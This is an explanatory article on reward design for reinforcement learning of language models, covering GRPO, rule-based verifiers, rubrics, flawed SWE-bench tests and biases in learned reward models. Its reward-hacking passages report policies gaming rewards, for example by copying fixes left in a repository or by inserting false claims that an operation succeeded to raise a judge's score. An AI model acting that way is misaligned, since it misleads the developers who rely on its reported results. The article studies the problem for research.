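# Reward design as a bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models

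## What a reward does in training a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task, giving each attempt a number, and changing the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a task. Reinforcement learning has become one of the main tools of post-training, the training that comes next. In this setting, the model being trained is called the policy, and the number is called the reward. Reward design means deciding what the reward should measure and then building whatever produces it.

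The policy's attempts depend on the prompts and the base model, and the reward determines which of those attempts become more common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the reward as setting the direction of optimisation.

### One training step

To train on a mathematics problem with a known answer, the training software gives the problem to the policy as a prompt and has it write several complete attempts, or rollouts. The rollouts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the policy assigns. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The software then updates the policy's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and rollouts with low rewards less likely, and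 repeats the process with the next batch of prompts.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 scored attempts. Over the run, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In other training runs, the policy often uses tools to act in an environment, such as a code repository or a simulated website, and the rollout includes those actions as well as any written answer. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the policy answers research questions using search tools, and one rollout includes its thinking steps, searches, citations and final answer.

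The update needs to know how good a rollout was compared with what one could expect on that prompt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected part. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to save that expense: it uses the other rollouts on the same prompt as the yardstick. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

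$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages come out at +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This is the form that divides by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Code that divides by one less than the group size gives ±0.87, which changes the size of the push and leaves its direction alone.)

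If all four rollouts earn the same reward, whether they all succeed or all fail, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations use a small stabilising constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its description of the method. All four advantages are then zero, so the group gives the policy no signal, even though it took as much computing to generate as any other.

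| Rewards of four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.01 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, a difference of two hundredths produces the same advantages as the difference between right and wrong, because the formula divides by the spread. This is harmless if the two hundredths reflect real quality, but if they are noise in the scoring, the update amplifies the noise. The division also shifts weight between prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed, or nearly all fail, get larger advantages. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half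 the group succeeds.

In the method's usual form, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping limits how much a change in probability can improve the objective in any one update, and a penalty grows as the policy's output distribution drifts from that of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy.

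### Where the number comes from

The verifier that needs the least compute is usually a program that applies fixed rules. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the answers. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. In training the later R1 model, it added a third, the share of words in the intended language, because the policy had been mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output more readable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that having a program that can check an answer does not determine what to reward,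 or by how much.

No program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For such tasks, developers can collect comparisons between pairs of responses and train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to rank outputs for about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used its score as the reward for the policy. They acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. A model can also make the comparisons. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, each judged four times by an earlier DeepSeek model with the order of the two responses shuffled.

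A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria, and a judge, a language model acting as verifier, marks a response against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of their medical and scientific prompts, labeled from "Essential" to "Pitfall", and turned the judge's assessment into a single reward. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the method. In their criterion-by-criterion version, the judge marks each item as met or unmet. *DR Tulu* allows half marks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" and is instructed to ignore style unless the criterion mentions it.

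These sources overlap. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checkable answer is a rubric with one criterion, marked by a program. Developers also combine sources. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using rule-based checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a small University of Washington experiment, reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy to produce the film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. Their reward was 1 if the line appeared anywhere in the output. A policy can improve its odds of earning that reward by rambling, since a longer text has more room for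 the line to appear, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

The GRPO formula could not have detected the problem, because the only information it uses about a rollout to compute the advantage is the reward. A rambling answer and a clean answer that both score 1 get the same advantage.

Every source of reward can be exploited in its own way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting learned rewards, exploiting test suites, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It did use them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. Rubrics can also be exploited, because training raises the judge's combined marks, which are still a proxy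 for quality (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Rule-based checks are harder to exploit on a mathematics answer than on a programming task, where a solution can pass the tests and still be wrong.

It is less certain how much reinforcement learning itself encourages such behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The paper treats the comparison as suggestive, which seems right because it covers only one model family under one protocol.

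### From comparisons to rubrics

The present methods grew out of a problem in robotics and games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observed that nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. Having a person score every attempt would take too much human time, because training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the agent would exploit weaknesses in the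 learned reward.

Researchers then applied the idea to text, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to instructions of all kinds, combining it with ordinary training on human demonstrations. Their labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the standard way to make a chat assistant.

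In 2024 and 2025, researchers turned to mathematics and code, where programs could replace the learned reward model. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its 2024 work on mathematics and published R1 in January 2025. Learned rewards remained in use, including in R1's training, but the largest gains in reasoning now came from rewarding answers that programs could check.

From 2025 onward, many groups turned to rubrics to reward work that has no answer key. Gunjal and colleagues used them for medicine and science, and *DR Tulu* used them for long research answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the idea of grading against written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which one fixed set of written principles guided the feedback on every prompt. The newer methods mostly use separate criteria for each prompt.

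### Four complaints, and a claim to test

People who build rewards complain of four things. Rewards are specific to tasks. When Gunjal and colleagues applied one generic rubric to every prompt, it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Making rewards also takes a lot of expert labour and computing. They are hard to inspect because, as Shan and Shao note, it is difficult to tell from a single number why one response scored above another. Finally, results that depend on them are hard to reproduce. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call reported gains "difficult to interpret and even harder to reproduce", and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same.

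Calling reward design the bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models is a stronger claim than these complaints, and it needs testing. A reward can be expensive and opaque while something else, such as the base model, the prompts or the computing budget, limits training more.

Clay and colleagues' experiment with a film quotation shows the base model in that role. They used a perfectly accurate reward to train models to produce the line. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model, never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did afterward, because every sample in every group received the same reward of zero. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that included the line, training with the same reward raised its rate to 100%.

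The same paper also has the best evidence for the opposite view. On one AIME problem, a reward for the final answer alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 4% to 10%, while a reward that gave partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. The better reward removed the limit, but only on a single problem whose solution the researchers already knew and could divide into steps by hand. Building such rewards for thousands of problems is the work at issue.

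Compute can limit results too. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped at that point with no reported change in the reward. The choice of prompts can matter even when rewards are random. Clay and colleagues found that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, trained with random rewards, improved on mathematics benchmarks if the prompts came from a narrow mathematical set, but gained little or nothing from a broad one.

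Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their wide survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that progress depends increasingly on coordinating the stages of training and less on any one objective. A fair test of whether reward design is the bottleneck would vary only the reward and hold the base model, prompts, algorithm and computing fixed. Much of the published evidence doesn't meet this standard because, as Pan and colleagues observe, the effect of a reward is mixed with the effects of the choice of algorithm, the selection and labelling of data, and the way the software samples rollouts.

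## Why each kind of task needs its own reward

Suppose a developer wants to train one policy to solve mathematics problems, fix bugs in Python libraries and answer patients' questions. The developer can use the same training algorithm for all three tasks, but each task needs its own reward because the attempts have almost nothing in common that a verifier could measure.

### A mathematics problem

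For a problem whose answer is 3 hours, the dataset supplies that as the reference answer. The checking program extracts the policy's final answer and uses hand-written rules about which expressions are equivalent to decide whether it matches the reference.

If the policy correctly answers "180 minutes" but the reference answer uses a different unit, a checking program with no rule for converting units gives a reward of 0. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, along with one from geometry, where 0.5π and 90° are the same angle. They tested three popular checking programs on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder datasets. GPT-4o judged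 which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the response or in the reference answer.

Wrong rejections can push training in the wrong direction. If all four rollouts in a GRPO group are correct but the program rejects one because it gives its answer in minutes, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the fourth, so the strongest push in the group is away from a correct solution. The policy may learn to write answers in the form the program accepts, which would limit the damage. However, Huang and colleagues found that wrong rejections became more common as the models producing the answers became stronger, because strong models solve problems with more complicated answers.

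A small language model reduced the problem by rechecking every answer that the program rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone, and training took about 26% longer. More accurate verifiers did not always lead to better training, because some models fine-tuned to verify answers did better on labeled examples but were easier for the policy to exploit. Empty characters or garbled text could fool all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, while those that gave only a verdict were harder to fool.

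Even a perfect comparison would give a lucky guess the same reward as a proof.

### A software bug

A bug fix has no final answer to extract, so the verifier has to run the repaired program. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source Python projects, works this way, and developers also train on tasks of the same form. The policy receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests that the verifier then runs. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and are run again to confirm that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The edit succeeds only if every test passes.

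The reference here is the original developers' fix and the tests they submitted with it. Somebody also has to install the right versions of the code's dependencies and make sure that the software running the tests reports their results correctly. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recall an early setup for repairing PHP in which the patched interpreter helped determine the results of its own tests.

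Developers write tests to check their own fix, and such tests can miss faults in somebody else's. One SWE-bench task concerns how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct fix converts the password to text first. The tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and strengthens the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human engineers had screened. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, or about 20%. Language models wrote the new tests and helped decide which alternative fixes were valid, so some of those rejections may be mistaken. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task in which the tests check the function that the bug report mentions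 but never run the later code that depends on it.

Code can also pass every reasonable test and still be poor. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

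Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check that three faults are fixed, although the bug report describes only one.

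It is less clear how common such wrong rejections are. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, or more if some of the unaudited tasks are also flawed. When METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, it found a wrong rejection in only 1 of 27 issues, but that is a very small sample. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they accept incomplete fixes.

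Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives, so it does not necessarily reduce both errors.

### A patient's question

A patient who asks about chest pain needs an accurate, complete and suitably urgent answer, and many different answers would meet that need. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *ConRub-Med* that responses to such questions may be partly correct, incomplete or wrong in clinically important ways, and that there is no easy way to check them automatically.

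HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion covers one expectation, such as getting a fact right or referring the patient to urgent care (*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge decides separately whether the response meets each one (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the response meets, divided by the total positive points available.

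Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about breathlessness, and subtracts 8 for stating a diagnosis as certain. A response that advises emergency care but says the patient is definitely having a heart attack earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of 15, or 0.13. If the same response also recommends a dangerous dose of aspirin, its score does not change, because no criterion covers doses.

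Most of the work of writing grading criteria for one medical conversation can't be reused for another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 35,028 (85%) were each specific to a single conversation, and the other 15% were shared across many conversations.

Medicine includes several kinds of task. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), the policy interviews a simulated patient, and the judge grades the whole transcript along with the diagnosis and treatment plan. Part of the reward depends on how well the policy takes the patient's history, responds to emotions and avoids repeating questions. A rubric for a single written answer would not need to cover these skills.

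The three checks are not interchangeable. Comparing a bug fix with the developers' text would reject many good fixes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in syntax from the developers' version. A test suite can't check medical advice, because there is no program to run. A rubric with a judge comes closest to working on every task, since a language model can read any of the three attempts. But a judge that only reads a patch has to guess what the code will do. On a mathematics problem, the judge must either solve the problem itself or have the reference answer, and with that answer a program can do the check using less compute.

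### Environment, task and grader

When the policy is an agent that acts over many steps, the developer also has to build an environment for it to act in. For an article published by the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell training environments, so some of them have a commercial interest in the subject. In their account, an environment consists of the actions the policy can take and everything that determines what those actions do, such as files or the state of a simulated application. A task adds a prompt and a grader, the interviewees' usual word for a verifier.

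One example is a copy of the spreadsheet program Excel. The environment supplies the working spreadsheet, the prompt is a request for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Another is a copy of the website Airbnb, filled with realistic listings. The policy receives a structured description of each page, clicks and types to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and submits an answer for the grader to check.

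One copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of building it. A coding environment more often contains just one task, since setting up a repository at a given point in its history is fairly cheap. In both cases, each task needs its own reference solution or tests.

A sound grader can give wrong rewards if the environment is faulty. One interviewee complained that many website copies are quickly generated, buggy and useless for training. Another described models that looked up a bug's solution in later versions of the code, which the developer had left in the repository. The tests worked correctly but rewarded the copied solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, reports the same behaviour in evaluations of coding agents and advises that tasks and scoring functions must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking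 a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

### Keeping tasks at a useful difficulty

Even with a correct grader and a working environment, a task that the policy always fails or always solves teaches it nothing, because GRPO needs rewards that differ within a group. If the policy solves a task with probability *p*, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of *G* contains both successes and failures is

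$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, *G* = 16 | Mixed groups, *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 2.5% | 33% | 80% |
| 30% or 70% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The table shows why group size matters to such a rule. At a 2.5% pass rate, two thirds of groups of 16 give the policy no learning signal, compared with a fifth of groups of 64.

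At the other end, one suggestion was to discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Nearly every group still contains both passes and failures at that point, so the task still provides a signal. Presumably the reason to drop it is that the policy has less left to gain from it than from a harder task. A task that may have cost between $200 and $2,000 is therefore useful for only a limited time, and it may be no use to a stronger policy.

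Some developers include tasks that the policy cannot yet solve. One interviewee described a mixture with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, in which the hardest tasks become learnable as training goes on. A task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible, which a second person can check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer. In OpenAI's audit, more than half of the tasks that its model kept failing were flawed. A low pass rate may reflect a bad verifier rather than a difficult task.

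### Two systems from 2026

Two technical reports from large Chinese developers show how teams handle many kinds of task in one training run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a model to simulate environments by predicting what they would return after an agent's action, such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen. The reward therefore measures how faithful the prediction is, not whether an agent completed a task.

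The model covers seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. In all of them, a judge scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is five times the mean score, so it ranges from 5 to 25, or is 0 if the judge returns no valid score. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team combined the rubric and the rule-based checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.

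What the five headings mean depends on the domain, so the team wrote a separate judge prompt for each domain. For terminal tasks, the judge is told to track the working directory from one command to the next. For tool calls, it is told to check that the output follows the required data format. The prompts also distinguish content that must match exactly, such as the contents of a file, from content that only has to be plausible, such as a process number that the operating system assigns arbitrarily. Without that distinction, the judge would mark down good predictions for getting unpredictable details wrong.

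The team also tried two simpler rewards, and both did worse. In one, a judge chose whether the new prediction or one from the initial policy was closer to the real output. Training converged slowly because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged because the judge's verdict was close to arbitrary when a prediction was nearly identical to the real output. The policy learned to exploit even the final rubric by inserting statements that the operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, which raised its scores without improving the simulation. To counter this, the team relied partly on the rule-based checks, which these statements don't affect.

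*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, trains an agent to carry out tasks for consumers, businesses and employees. Its developers generated 52,361 tasks, each with metadata, in 5,018 simulated environments. During reinforcement learning, a router uses the metadata to send each rollout to a rule-based check, a rubric or both. The rule-based checks extract an answer and compare it with a reference, or test whether the output has the right structure. The rubrics combine general criteria with criteria for the particular task. Both kinds of reward end up as 0 or 1. If a rule-based check fails to run, a judge evaluates the rollout instead.

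The router chooses among existing rewards, so people still have to make them. For some planning tasks, the developers used a solver, a program that computes the best solution, to produce a trustworthy reference. They acknowledge that each new type of task needs a new or adapted solver, which makes the method harder to extend to new domains.

They also had to match the tasks to their policy. They measured its pass rate on each task and chose about 5,000 with pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 80%. When every rollout on a task fails, the software starts the policy partway through a known successful attempt, at first skipping about 20% of it. It skips further ahead until a rollout succeeds or it reaches the retry limit, then moves the starting point back toward the beginning as the policy improves. The method requires a successful attempt for each task and an environment that reaches exactly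 the same state when the software replays that attempt.

*AgentOmnia* raised the pass rate on the harder part of its developers' own benchmark from 9.16% to 37.11%. That gain comes from new data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it does not show how much the choice of reward contributed.

### Could one reward serve every task?

If skills learned under one reward carried over to every other task, developers would need only one good reward. An experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* seems to support this idea. It applied reinforcement learning on terminal data alone to a model with no training in simulation. The model's score on terminal tasks rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps. Its scores also rose in three domains it had not trained on: from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 in tool calls.

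These large gains suggest that a developer may not need training data for every domain. They show that the policy's skill transferred, but the team still needed a different judge prompt to measure the result in each domain, so they don't show that one reward can serve them all. All four domains involve the same job, predicting the text that a computer will return, and the experiment did not include the three domains with graphical interfaces. It can't settle whether most of what a policy learns about fixing a bug would help it advise a patient. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, though that is a single person's impression.

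Rewards themselves seem to transfer when the tasks are closely related. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced rubrics for individual questions with reusable criteria that express recurring principles of a good medical answer. Policies trained on these criteria performed about as well as policies trained on rubrics that people had written for each question, at much lower cost. This result is better than the one Gunjal and colleagues got with a single generic rubric, probably because the reusable criteria were still specific to healthcare. Rule-based checking did not transfer well even from mathematics to general science in Huang and colleagues' tests, where one of the programs recognised only 47% of the correct science answers.

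A more promising version of the idea uses one capable judge for every task and changes only its instructions, which is roughly what *Qwen-AgentWorld* does. Developers then don't have to train a new verifier for each domain, but a person or program still has to supply the criteria and reference answers, which is a large part of the work in medicine or software engineering.

The remaining option is to train a reward model on so many comparisons that it needs no instructions. Pan and colleagues argue that this may not work because no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the text a policy could write, and training moves the policy's responses further from those the reward model was trained on.

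## Learned reward models and what their scores hide

Developers can rarely write a program to check for tact or helpfulness, and writing criteria for every prompt is slow. A learned reward model avoids both jobs. People or other models pick the better of two responses, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. The network will then score any response to any prompt, including kinds of response that the comparisons didn't include.

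### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. Most then train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. For a prompt *x* and responses *A* and *B*, the probability that *A* beats *B* is

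$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller chooses *A* is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.73. If the labeller chooses *A*, the loss (the number that training minimises) is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller chooses *B*, which had a predicted probability of 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) expresses this loss as log(1 + *e*^(rejected − chosen)), averaged over all comparisons.

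| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it slightly by widening the score gap on a pair the model already ranks correctly.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss as 2 and 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, would not change how well the model fits the comparisons. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer about tax therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better, and a 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4 from another. The constant can change which responses pass a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 3",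 but it doesn't affect GRPO, which removes it by subtracting the group's mean score.

The score also doesn't show why a response was preferred. Suppose the chosen response was more accurate than its rival, but also longer and bulleted. The loss falls by the same amount whether the network learns to reward the accuracy, the length or the bullets. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) observes that a single score compresses many different human judgments. It also hides how strongly labellers disagreed. If 73 of 100 labellers choose *A*, the best-fitting difference between the scores of *A* and its rival is about 1, whether the other 27 barely minded *A* or found it offensive.

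### Equally good answers, unequal scores

Comparison datasets usually mark one answer in every pair as better, although many prompts have several equally good answers. Reward models trained on this data can then give equally correct answers different scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork reward model scored the answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles together, scored −1.7 and −8.2. Robert Farah, one of the men's doubles winners, scored −19.3, below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won no Wimbledon title that year.

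These gaps matter in training. A GRPO group made up of the answers Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh and Farah's partner Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4) would have advantages of +0.93, +0.86, −0.27 and −1.52. All four answers are correct, but the strongest push would move the model away from Cabal.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose separately measuring how often a better response outscores a worse one and how often equally good responses score within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model scored 83% on the first measure and 25% on the second for this prompt. They also prove that a reward model can be perfect on the first and still poor on the second. To address this, they run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much each score varies, and group together scores too close to distinguish given that variation.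 In tests on instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse than policies trained on the raw ones, and were often much better.

### Values inherited from the base model

An opaque network can still be tested on every possible response if the responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models from the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies, which include word fragments, emoji and bits of code, have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

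The models' mean scores over their shared tokens ranged from −30.4 to +16.6. Their rankings also differed, even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly broken code.

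Both models also rank ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. A labeller who rejects a hateful response is objecting to the hatred, but the comparison doesn't record which words were at fault.

The contrast between love and freedom came from a single prompt. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested it on the same ten models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a dictionary, validated by psychologists, that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "friends"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion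 words lower. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. The difference is relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assign to these words before they are trained into reward models. To rule out differences in data and method, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. They also tried subsets of 13,000 to 106,000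 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference to the gap, but the number of comparisons mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap. That is about one and a half times as many as DeepSeek used for R1's helpfulness reward model.

More data did not always narrow the gap between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. By 106,000 comparisons, its gap from the Llama-based model had not narrowed, and if anything had widened. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

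All of this evidence comes from very short answers, and the reward models trained for the controlled comparison had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The study measured reward models, not policies trained with them, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a user would notice. But it does show that two teams could use the same comparisons and training recipe and still end up rewarding different things because they started from different base models, and the training loss would not reveal the difference.

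### What reward models memorise

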